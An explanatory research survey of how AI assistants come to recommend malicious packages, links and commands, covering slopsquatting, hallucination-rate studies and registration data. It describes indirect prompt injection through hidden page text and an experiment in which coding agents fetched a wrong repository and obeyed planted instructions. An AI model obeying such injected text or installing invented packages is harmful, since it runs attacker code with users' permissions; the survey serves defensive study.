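# Poisoned recommendations: malicious links, packages and commands in the advice of AI assistants

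## How an assistant comes to recommend something harmful

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer a practical question with a website address, the name of software to install, or a command to paste into a terminal. Each of these is an identifier, a string that fetches or runs something when a person or program uses it. What it fetches depends on who controls the name at that moment, and the wording of the answer doesn't show who that is. A recommendation is poisoned when following it leads to something an attacker controls. An attacker can often achieve this by owning a name that the assistant is going to give out anyway, without breaking into the assistant or the user's computer.

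### What a name leads to

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which are reusable pieces of code that a public registry stores under unique names. PyPI is the main registry for Python and npm the one for JavaScript. The usual command in Python is "pip install" followed by a package name. The program that runs the command, called a package manager, sends the name to the registry, downloads whatever is stored under it, and does the same for every other package that the first one needs. It does not check whether the package is the one the user meant. The security researcher Alex Birsan opened *Dependency Confusion*, a 2021 account of an attack on this process, with a remark on "the level of trust we put in a simple command".

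Harmful code in a package can run during installation, if the package has an install script, or later, when the programmer's own software loads it. In July 2026, version 12 of the npm program stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) by GitHub, which owns npm. The change does not affect code that runs on loading. It also does not stop npx, a companion command, from fetching a package and running it straight away. According to npm's documentation, these one-off runs have no project file in which to record approvals for install scripts, so a user who wants those scripts to run has to allow them through a separate setting.

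A web address works similarly. The browser looks up the domain, connects to whatever server the domain's holder has chosen, and displays the page it returns, which may be a perfect copy of a bank's login page. A pasted command gives an attacker more access, because the computer runs it with the user's own permissions. Many legitimate installation guides offer a single line that downloads and runs a script, so a malicious line in the same form does not look odd.

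Anyone can register a package name or a domain that nobody holds. In a 2017 incident report, the Python Security Response Team traced the resulting attacks to systems that allow publication without formal prior review, and listed npm, the Ruby registry and the domain name system alongside PyPI. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of the package names that models invent, describes an attacker who needs only an email address and whose first upload neither PyPI nor npm reviews.

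On July 28, 2026, GitHub announced that npm would automatically scan new packages before anyone can install them (*npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, holds it for human review, or blocks it. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change and expects it to catch crude malware, but to miss packages whose first version is clean and whose harmful part arrives in an update weeks later. That weakness matters here because an attacker who has claimed a useful name can wait before adding the harmful part. PyPI's equivalent acts after publication. PyPI (2024) described a quarantine meant to shorten the time during which users can install a malicious project, when the registry had one full-time security employee.

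An attacker cannot claim every package name that a model makes up, even when no existing package uses it. On npm, an organization can own a prefix, called a scope, and outsiders cannot publish under it. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes two more obstacles. The .NET registry reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google. Go packages are located at web or repository addresses, and an attacker cannot use a made-up address if someone else already holds the domain or account in it.

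### Memory and retrieval

An assistant gets its identifiers either from what its language model learned in training (memory) or from pages and documents it fetches while answering (retrieval).

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It does not consult a list of packages when it writes a package name. Real names follow conventions, and many join a framework's name to a task's name with a hyphen. A model that has seen thousands of such names can produce a new one as easily as a real one, because the name only has to fit the pattern, whether or not anybody has published a package under it. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park examined the output of eleven models and found that they spliced familiar fragments into names that did not exist, mostly when a task called for several new or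 obscure libraries at once.

Models also get names wrong in ways other than splicing. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, developers install the image library Pillow but refer to it in code as PIL. Churilov suggests that several companies' models learn the same mistake from tutorials that use the informal name, and that this is one reason why five models from four companies shared 104 invented names. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. A model may also recommend a package that has disappeared since its training, or have to guess the name of one that became popular afterward. Guessing is especially hard on GitHub, where a project's address includes the account that owns it. People remember the project but forget the account, so the model has to supply it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models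 usually got the account wrong for projects that had recently become popular.

Current models invent package names at a modest rate, between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of package mentions in Churilov's measurements. These names are hard for users to spot. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present them as confidently as real ones.

Retrieval reduces the invention of package names, since an assistant that searches can discover that a package does not exist, but it does not eliminate the problem. Park tested a coding tool with live web search and still found occasional invented names, some of them borrowed from JavaScript and presented as Python. Spracklen and colleagues call reliance on existence checks a dangerous misconception, because the check succeeds once an attacker has registered the invented name. Retrieval also adds a danger that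 memory alone does not have, because the answer now depends on pages that strangers wrote and can change at any time. One answer can combine an explanation from a retrieved page with a package name from memory, and the user usually cannot tell which is which.

### Four routes to a poisoned answer

**An attacker registers a name the model invented.** An attacker asks a model for a package that converts one file format to another, and the model invents a plausible name. The attacker registers it. A month later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the attacker's code. This is called slopsquatting, and it works only if the model gives the same invented name more than once. Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names do come back when someone repeats the question. Attackers can also register web addresses that a model invents, which are called phantom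 domains.

**A malicious page found by search.** A user asks where to download a video editor. The assistant searches the web, finds an attacker's imitation of the software maker's page, and gives the user the link. The assistant invents nothing and may summarize the page accurately. The attacker manipulated the search results so that the assistant would find the page.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an assistant reads. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of backup programs, and one of the pages the assistant reads contains text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI systems to favor a particular download. The language model receives the user's request and the page as one run of text, with no reliable marker of which part has authority, so it may follow the hidden instruction. In earlier demonstrations, according to Spira and colleagues,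 attackers delivered the text by email, calendar invitation or shared document. On the open web, the attacker has to wait for an assistant to visit the page.

Some assistants let users publish a conversation as a web page. An attacker steers a conversation until it contains harmful installation steps, publishes it, and spreads the link. Visitors see the assistant company's real domain in the address bar and instructions laid out as the assistant's answer. Checking the domain, the standard advice against fake websites, therefore gives them false reassurance.

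### Who has to act, and what an agent changes

An invented package name does harm only if an attacker registers it, the model produces it again, and somebody installs the package. A malicious page reaches the user when a search engine returns it and an assistant repeats it. A hidden instruction works only if an assistant reads the page containing it and follows the instruction. When the harmful advice is on the assistant's own site, the model has already written it in the attacker's session, and the attack succeeds once a reader runs the command.

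With an ordinary chat assistant, a person still decides whether to act on the advice, but that may be a weak safeguard. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database library's documentation in July 2025 and finding that the package it named did not exist, a mistake that human authors make too. If an attacker had registered that name, npx would have displayed it and asked whether to proceed. "I would've just hit y. Everyone does," Eriksen wrote, adding that nothing in the question distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool. Eriksen is guessing about other developers, but it is hard to see how a more careful person could have spotted malware from that prompt.

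An agent, an assistant that acts through tools, can run a recommended command itself instead of leaving that to the user. Park describes how OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that failed to run, then recommended installing a package that did not exist. The person who typed the command got an error. Park's other example is OpenAI's Codex CLI, which in its automatic mode runs such install commands as it works. Skill files, the reusable instructions that agents load for a kind of task, can spread a wrong package name from one agent to many. In January 2026, Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reported an invented package name in 237 GitHub repositories, with some agents already trying to install it.

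Spira and colleagues combined two of the routes in a controlled attack on commercial agents. The user only asks the agent to fetch a well-known project by name. The agent fills in the wrong account from memory and downloads a repository that the researchers had prepared under that account. Instructions planted in the repository then enter the model's input, and the agent follows them using whatever tools it has, including the terminal. Coding assistants carried out the instructions in 20 to 65 percent of trials, depending on the product. An agent that asks before every command would interrupt the attack only if the user checks the account name and knows the right one.

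### Earlier attacks on names

Attackers exploited mistaken names long before language models supplied them. Typosquatting began with web domains, when people registered misspellings of popular addresses and waited for others to mistype them. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, an undergraduate at the University of Hamburg, measured how well the technique worked on the Python, Ruby and JavaScript package registries. According to the Python Security Response Team's report, eleven malicious packages went up on PyPI in June 2017 under names resembling familiar ones, and stayed for three months. They also installed the module that the victim expected, so nothing seemed wrong. That September Benjamin Bach and Hanno Böck registered some likely names defensively and counted about 7,500 attempted installations in four days. This was roughly 0.006 percent of PyPI's downloads in the period, or nearly 2,000 mistakes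 a day.

Dependency confusion, which Birsan disclosed in February 2021, works even when a developer types the package name correctly. Companies keep private packages in their own registries, but a package manager may also check the public registry. If an attacker publishes a package there with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, the package manager will install the attacker's copy in some configurations. Willison (2021) singled out an option of Python's pip that behaves this way. According to Nesbitt, a developer who created the package index Ecosyste.ms, Birsan got code running inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. Finding the private names took laborious searching through leaked files. Nesbitt has since argued that language models could be used to find them instead, because their training data includes leaked code and they may repeat a company's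 internal names to its own staff. Nesbitt calls this speculative and knows of no real case.

In June 2023, Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, showed that attackers could exploit a model's mistakes instead of a person's. For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, he put 428 common programming questions about Node.js and Python to ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model, and more than 120 of the answers included at least one unpublished package. To test the attack, he published a harmless package under one of those names. Then, posing as a victim, he asked a similar question, received the same name, and installed the package, which reported the computer's details back to him.

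In a second demonstration, Lanyado tested the idea on the public. Models kept recommending a wrong package name for a real tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so late in 2023 he uploaded an empty package under that name. He uploaded another under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. After three months he counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of more than 15,000 and cautions that AI-generated code may not have caused them. The caution is fair because Lanyado also found the wrong name in the installation instructions of a research repository from the Chinese company Alibaba, and people could have copied it from there.

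The practice got the name "slopsquatting" in April 2025, when Nesbitt and Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, were discussing the logs that registries keep of requests for nonexistent packages. These logs, which Nesbitt has since heard people call "toxic waste", show which invented names people try to install, and so which ones an attacker would most want. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson proposed this one, from "slop", slang for careless AI output. Nesbitt then posted it on the social network Mastodon, calling it "the AI brother of typosquatting" in a post that Willison reproduced. By April 8, Gooding (2025) had explained the term on the blog of the security company Socket.

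## Counting the package names that models invent

Slopsquatting is worth an attacker's effort only if models invent package names fairly often and repeat some of them. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured both by generating 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7 percent. Churilov repeated the experiment with five newer models in April 2026 and, after correcting the count in November, reported rates between 3.63 and 5.02 percent.

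Other researchers have published figures ranging from 0.22 percent to 46.15 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers count, so the procedure needs explaining before the results.

### Choosing the questions

Half of the prompts in the 2024 study came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Spracklen and colleagues picked 240 subject tags and took the 20 most upvoted questions under each, once for 2023 and once for all earlier years. For the other half, they collected the descriptions of the most downloaded packages in each registry and had Meta's Llama-2 model turn each description into a one-sentence coding task. At least one real package fits each of these tasks, while a Stack Overflow question may not need a package.

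Churilov reused these 39,969 prompts unchanged, giving each one to each model once, but found the opposite pattern. In 2024, 15 of the 16 models tested in Python and all 14 tested in JavaScript did worse on the Stack Overflow questions than on the synthetic tasks. In 2026, all five models did worse on the synthetic tasks, where they invented about 5 percent of the packages they named, against 2 to 3 percent on the Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that synthetic prompts stray from the material that models learned in training, but this does not explain why older models did better on the same synthetic prompts. A difference in how the researchers collected package names is a likelier cause.

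Both studies found that models invented more names when the question or package had been popular in 2023 than when it was older. For the 2024 models, part of the explanation was that training had ended too early to include the newer material. That explanation is weaker for models released in late 2025 and 2026. Perhaps newer packages appear in fewer tutorials and examples.

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, used far fewer tasks. They combined 13 tasks with seven phrasings and repeated each combination five times, giving 455 answers per model and programming language. Some of the tasks involved technologies that do not exist. When a request named a nonexistent package, models produced invented names at nearly twice the usual rate, though the researchers caution that they made few such requests. A test that includes these questions partly measures how readily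 a model accepts a false premise, but most users who ask for help with a real task do not supply a wrong name.

### Finding the names in an answer

An install command names a package, while an import statement, which loads outside code into a program, names a module, a unit of code inside a package. The two names can differ, as when the package Pillow is imported as PIL. A researcher who reads package names directly from import statements will therefore sometimes mistake a real module's name for an invented package.

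Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements for this reason. They collected names from install commands, which appeared in 7 percent of the output, then showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required. Separately, they repeated the original task and asked which packages would be useful for it. Nearly all the names came from the answers to these two questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied only 1,381 of 76,313 names.

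The 2024 rates therefore reflect what models say when asked for packages, more than what they write into code unprompted. The instructions also required the model to begin its reply with a package name whenever it was given a task or a piece of code, so it was not allowed to answer "none" even if the task needed only Python itself. This may well have led models to name packages for Stack Overflow questions that needed none, which would explain the poor results on those prompts.

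Churilov counted names that appeared in the answer itself, in both install commands and import statements. The extraction program took only the first package after each "pip install" and looked for "npm install" only inside blocks of code. It ignored other ways of listing or installing packages, so it missed some names. Like the 2024 study, Churilov's reports invented names as a share of all package mentions, but the two studies took those mentions from different places, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between them means very little.

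In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna and colleagues took names from import statements and looked them up as package names. Their rates of invented packages probably include some correct imports, particularly for Python, where the name used to import a package often differs from the name used to install it.

### Deciding which names are invented

The researcher next looks up each name in the registry. A missing name is not necessarily invented, because modules in Python's standard library, such as "os" and "json", come with the language and have no entry of their own on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as inventions raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent across eight small open models. With one of the defenses they tested, the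 overestimate reached 9.4 percentage points.

Churilov checked for the same mistake and found no standard-library names among the candidates. It is less clear whether the mistake affected the 2024 study, in which Spracklen and colleagues compared the models' package lists with lists of names from PyPI and npm. Djire and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of this kind overstated the problem, but they measured the error on their own models, not on the 2024 answers.

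The count also depends on the date of the lookup. Spracklen and colleagues used lists of registered names from January 10, 2024. If an attacker had already registered an invented name by then, it counted as real, so they describe their rates as a lower bound. Krishna and colleagues instead counted a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about it.

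Churilov counted a package name as invented if the package did not exist when the model named it. He queried the live registry for each name by two methods on November 7, 2026, and again by both methods the next day, and treated the name as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. If a package did exist, he compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted the name as invented if the package was published later. Without that rule, the count would have missed the names that somebody registered after the answer. These made up about 1 percent of the total within six months and include the names most likely to be dangerous.

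Churilov's earlier versions had used package lists from 2025 and had treated some module names as package names. The correction for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, shows how much this mattered:

| Reason for removal | Mentions removed | Mentions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting count | | 1,394 |
| Correct module name of a real package | 189 | 1,205 |
| Package already existed | 51 | 1,154 |
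| Name the registry would not accept | 44 | 1,110 |
| Status unclear | 11 | 1,099 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 | 1,098 |

The rate for this model fell from 4.62 to 3.63 percent. Of the 1,394 names counted as invented, 241, or about 17 percent, were counting errors: correct module names, packages that already existed and one spelling variant. The largest group of errors consisted of import statements that would have worked. Names that the registry would not accept, such as those containing spaces, are real mistakes by the model, but attackers cannot register them.

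A module name stayed in the count if any answer used it in an install command, which is sensible because anyone who runs the command is exposed to whoever registers that name. Even after the correction, import statements that use rarer modules can still count as inventions, because Churilov relied on a public table of about 1,157 module names and their packages.

### Choosing what to divide by

The two rates that Churilov reports use different denominators:

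- Mention-level rate = invented package mentions ÷ all package mentions
- Generation-level rate = answers with at least one invented package ÷ all answers

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages roughly 30,200 times, and 1,098 of those mentions (3.63 percent) were of invented names. About 935 of its 39,969 answers (2.34 percent) contained an invented name. The rate per answer is lower because many answers named no package, even though an answer that names several has more chances to include an invented one. The five models averaged only about 0.7 mentions per prompt.

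The choice of denominator changes which model looks best:

| Model | Invented mentions | Share of mentions | Share of answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

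Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. It refused 31.51 percent of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it does not affect the mention-level rate, but it counts as a harmless answer in the generation-level rate. Excluding refusals, about 3.1 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contained an invented package, compared with 2.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4-mini then has only the third-lowest rate per answer.

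Churilov also counts empty answers and the reply "none" as refusals. Spracklen and colleagues had told models to reply "None" when a question needed no code. If Churilov kept that instruction, some of these refusals were correct answers.

The mention-level rate is more relevant to someone about to install a package that a model has named. Someone running a coding assistant may care more about the share of answers that expose a user to an invented name. Neither rate measures whether the answers are useful, and a model can improve both by naming fewer packages. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) therefore adds the share of answers that contain at least one real package. An answer counts toward that share even if the package doesn't suit the task.

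Djire and colleagues calculated the rate of invented names across all the packages a model named, and also averaged the rates for individual prompts. If one answer names a single real package and another names nine packages, six of them invented, the pooled rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The average of the two answers' rates (0 and 67 percent) is 33 percent. The two rates differ in practice because models that produce long lists tend to invent names in them. For the smallest Qwen model, the pooled rate was 47.9 percent and the per-prompt average was 30.0 percent.

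*Importing Phantoms* reports the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, which ranges from 0.22 percent (one answer out of 455) to 46.15 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable to rates based on individual package mentions. A similar mismatch may partly explain why estimates for OpenAI's older models disagree. Spracklen and colleagues found rates of 5.76 percent for GPT-3.5 and 4.05 percent for GPT-4, and noted that Lanyado's were four to six times higher. Lanyado's 2023 test counted answers rather than mentions. If his later test did too, that difference explains part of the gap.

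### The 2024 results

The 16 models in the 2024 study named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7 percent, did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The overall percentage is a poor estimate for any particular assistant because 13 of the models were open, many of them small. The other three, the "commercial" group, were all OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59 percent in Python and 4.00 percent in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B, an open model from Meta, had the highest, 26.12 percent in Python and 35.71 percent in JavaScript.

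Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4 percent were within two changes of a real package, and 48.6 percent needed six or more. A filter that flags names close to popular ones, a reasonable defense against typosquatting, would therefore miss many of them. Of the invented Python names, 8.7 percent were real JavaScript packages, and only 0.17 percent were packages that had once existed but no longer did.

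To test repeatability, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 percent of cases, never in 39 percent, and only some of the time in about 18 percent. A name that appears once may be a one-off or almost certain to recur, so researchers need to repeat the prompt to find out which.

The repeat test is the best evidence that invented names are stable enough to exploit, but it probably overstates how often different users would get the same name. The researchers repeated each prompt word for word, whereas two users with the same problem will usually describe it differently. They also ran the test only in Python, on four models that are now old. In the main experiment, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.01 for package lists. At that level,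 a model gives nearly the same reply every time. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, it would explain some of the repetition.

### What changed by 2026

The most visible change is that the open model's rate of invented names is now close to those of commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.80 percent of the packages it named, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The differences among these three are too small to rank them by their rate per mention. Churilov suggests several possible reasons why the rates have converged, including better selection of training data and similar training methods across companies, but did not test them.

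We can infer little from one large open model about the small ones that people run on their own machines. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and found pooled rates of invented names between 16.1 and 47.9 percent. In the three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Krishna and colleagues also found lower rates in larger models. This suggests that much of the 2024 gap between commercial and open models came from size and capability rather than openness itself. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for it.

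It is harder to tell whether commercial models have improved. Churilov puts the best 2026 model, Claude Haiku 4.5, practically level with GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.63 against 3.59 percent. But the older figure covers only Python, while the newer one combines Python and JavaScript. In Python, Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo, at 4.38 percent. In JavaScript, its rate was about half of GPT-4 Turbo's, at 2.04 against 4.00 percent. Because the names were collected in different ways, these differences are weak evidence of a real decline in Python or a real improvement in JavaScript.

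The same caution applies to the reversal between the languages. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher average rate, 21.3 percent against 15.8 percent for Python. In 2026 Python was worse for every model:

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% |

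Churilov thinks that Python's less regular naming gives models more ways to make up a plausible but wrong name, and notes that the difference remained after known module names were removed. Rarer module names stayed in the count, however, and would still inflate the Python figures, since mismatches between module and package names are mainly a Python problem. Krishna and colleagues raise a simpler effect in discussing their own results. npm holds several times as many packages as PyPI, so a name that a model makes up for JavaScript is more likely to match an existing package. The name is then counted as real, even if the model was guessing. This is not obviously better for the user, because that package may be unrelated to the task or malicious.

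### Names that several models share

An attacker gains more from a name that many assistants produce than from one that a single model repeats. In the 2024 study, 81 percent of the distinct invented names each came from only one model. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because their 16 models included several from the same families, which presumably shared training data.

In 2026, Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and 104 of them, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, appeared in the output of all five models. These shared names are under 5 percent of the total but account for 42 percent of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). A statistic that gives every name equal weight, like the 81 percent from 2024, does not show this concentration. Even if most invented names come from only one model, a user who receives an invented name has a fair chance of receiving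 one that all five models produce.

Churilov compared the names invented by pairs of models and found that, on average, 21.9% of a pair's combined names were produced by both models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, 344 out of 1,005. Churilov could not tell whether they had learned from the same sources or had arrived at the same naming habits independently.

The shared names also look different from most names invented in 2024. Of the 104, 54 are one character away from a registered package. Some of this closeness is accidental, because the registries together hold about 5 million names and almost any short string resembles one of them. When Churilov allowed two changes instead of one, 81 of the 104 matched a registered name. Still, defenses against typosquatting may catch more of the shared names than the 2024 results suggest. Not all of the 104 are open to attackers, because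 four of the JavaScript names fall within an organization's scope.

Churilov gave each model each prompt only once, so the study did not include an equivalent of the ten-repeat test. However, some invented names recurred in answers to different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names.

### Newer models and agents that search

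The prompts that Churilov reused had been public since January 2025, and the 2026 models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. The models also answered without searching the web or consulting a registry. To save money, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting, so the result may not hold at higher settings. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a different model during the experiment. Churilov calls the five models the 2026 frontier, but GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their companies' cheaper models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

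Nobody seems to have repeated the count on those newer models. The nearest measurement is of a different task, advising programmers which version of a package to upgrade to. Compare the Cloud describes how Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software packages, tested nearly 37,000 such recommendations from models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. About one in 16 was hallucinated. Newer models made fewer of these errors than older ones, but more often advised leaving a package as it was. This looks like the familiar trade-off in which a model that invents less also recommends less. The tests don't give a rate for invented packages, because a model can recommend a nonexistent version of a real package.

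The effect of search is clearer, although the evidence concerns GitHub repositories. Spira and colleagues asked the coding agent Cursor CLI, with three models, to fetch projects by name, and obtained 1,381 usable results. When the agent searched the web first, it found the right repository 93.4 percent of the time. When it didn't search, it gave a wrong address 99.1 percent of the time. The projects had only recently become popular, so the error rate without search is far higher than one would expect for ordinary requests. The researchers let the agent decide whether to search, and it didn't in 32 percent of the runs. Whether an assistant can search is therefore a poor guide to its error rate unless one also knows how often it does.

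Search might likewise remove most invented package names and leave a minority, but no comparable test has established this for packages. Such a test would need to record whether the agent searched before each recommendation, and to include packages published after the model's training as well as familiar ones.

A rate per package also doesn't show how many packages an agent adds in a day's work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) reports that 1.3 percent of the changes it examined, all proposed by coding agents, added a new package to the project's list of requirements, rising to 2.8 percent in Python. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because an agent may try to install a package, get an error, and choose another before it proposes a change, and the finished change would show no trace of the attempt. If an attacker had registered the first package's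 name, the harmful code could already have run.

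## Finding out whether attackers claim invented names

The rate at which models invent package names measures the opportunity for attackers. It is harder to find out whether attackers take that opportunity. Researchers can look up registrations in the public registries, but a registry does not record why one person chose a name or why another installed the package.

### How often somebody registers an invented name

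The best data on registrations come from an accidental leak. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the package names that all five models in his study had invented. The next day he mistakenly uploaded the list to the study's public code repository, and a copy went into an open research archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. He noticed in July, but the list remained available in the archive and in older versions of the repository until November 7, and someone else's copy is still public. He had also printed some of the names in earlier versions of his paper.

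Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment, which compares groups that circumstances, not the researcher, created. If publishing invented names helps attackers, they should have claimed the published names more often than similar names that stayed private. He wrote down his method before looking up any registrations, although only his own timestamps confirm this. He compared the 104 published names, which all five models had invented, mainly with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five had invented. He then sorted the names by length and by how often the models had used them, and kept only the categories that contained both published and unpublished names.

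| Names | Registered by November 7 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All invented names | 25 of 2,282 | 1.1% |
| All published names | 1 of 104 | 1.0% |
| All unpublished names | 24 of 2,178 | 1.1% |
| Published names in the main comparison | 0 of 87 | 0.0% |
| Unpublished names in the main comparison | 2 of 101 | 2.0% |

Publishing the names had no detectable effect on registrations, but the groups were small. Churilov calculates that the main comparison could reliably have detected a rise from 1 percent only if the rate had reached about 10.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher. A tenfold increase is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is still plausible. If publication had raised the rate from 1 to 2 percent, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance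 of seeing no registrations among 87 names.

The leak was also obscure, and attackers had little need of it because they can query the models themselves, which cost Churilov about $1,160. Names printed in a paper are easier to find than names in a repository folder, and the only published name that somebody registered was one of the 13 printed ones, but one registration is too few to support a conclusion. PyPI's rules may also have hidden an effect. Its security team told Churilov that it had left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names he disclosed open to registration. He does not give the equivalent number for the comparison group.

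The contents of the 25 packages matter more for judging the threat than the effect of publication. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. The publisher of one described it as a name reservation, and Churilov found no code in the other, which he checked because he had printed its name. He did not inspect the files of the remaining 22, so between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 names were registered maliciously, or 0.04 to 1 percent.

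Some of those 22 packages may belong to people who have never heard of slopsquatting. Developers and models follow the same conventions when they make up names, so they will sometimes choose the same one. Churilov did not track a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model produces, so his study can't show whether models' inventions attract registrants. His six months may also be too short. Half of the registered names in the unpublished group were registered after 89 days or more, so people may well register some of the others next year.

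### Names with malware in their past

Churilov also found that the models he tested recommended at least 23 names under which somebody had already published malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Both registries had removed the harmful packages, most or all of them before the models answered his prompts.

He calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems too strong for the 13 on npm, because npm replaces a package it removes for malware with its own placeholder, which keeps others from claiming the name. The ten PyPI packages are simply gone, and the danger depends on whether PyPI lets anyone reuse their names.

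The finding means that somebody who took a model's advice while the malware was available could have installed it. But the attackers didn't necessarily choose the names because models suggest them. Typosquatters also want plausible names, and some of this malware may predate the models' recommendations.

### Three claimed names

Three names come up repeatedly in discussions of slopsquatting. Researchers hold two of them, and the third belonged to a package that collected data from people's computers for reasons that are still disputed.

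Lanyado uploaded his empty Hugging Face package under the name **huggingface-cli**. He found the name while asking four models more than 40,000 how-to questions, according to SecurityWeek. Hugging Face has a command called huggingface-cli, but it comes in a package with a different name, so a person could easily get the package name wrong without a model's help.

According to a March 2024 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, several large businesses had published code that relied on the wrong name, and bad AI advice had led to thousands of installations. The installations harmed nobody. Lanyado could adjust for downloads by automated scanners, but he could not tell how many of the remaining downloads came from developers who had asked a model and how many came from developers who had copied Alibaba's instructions or guessed that the package and the command shared a name.

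The npm package **unused-imports** comes closest to a real attack. Its name is a shortened form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a genuine plugin for the code checker ESLint. According to OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (October 27, 2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, installing unused-imports made npm fetch a second package from a private web domain, and that package ran a program for stealing credentials. Two days later, Koi Security reported that unused-imports was one of 126 npm packages from a single source, with more than 86,000 downloads in total, and named the campaign PhantomRaven.

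Koi also argued that the campaign's author had chosen names that AI assistants invent. Its evidence is that the names look like shortened versions of real ones, but it did not report asking a model for recommendations and getting these names back. Many of the names have a simpler explanation. ESLint and Babel, another JavaScript tool, let programmers leave out the standard prefix when they list a plugin in a settings file, so a person who copies the short form from that file gets this kind of name.

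Other names on Koi's list contain company names or look like private packages, which fits dependency confusion better. The version number of unused-imports, 9.9.0, also fits dependency confusion better, because a high version number gives an attacker no advantage when a model made up the name.

The motive became less clear in March 2026. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, reported 88 more packages from the same source. They compared the hidden code across the campaign, including the code behind unused-imports, and found that 257 of its 259 lines had never changed. The code collected email addresses, information about automated build systems and details of the computer. A day after publishing, they added that the packages' author was reportedly a known security researcher. They still called the code malware because it collected far more data than a harmless test needs,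 the author could change it at any moment and kept switching accounts, and nothing in the packages mentioned research.

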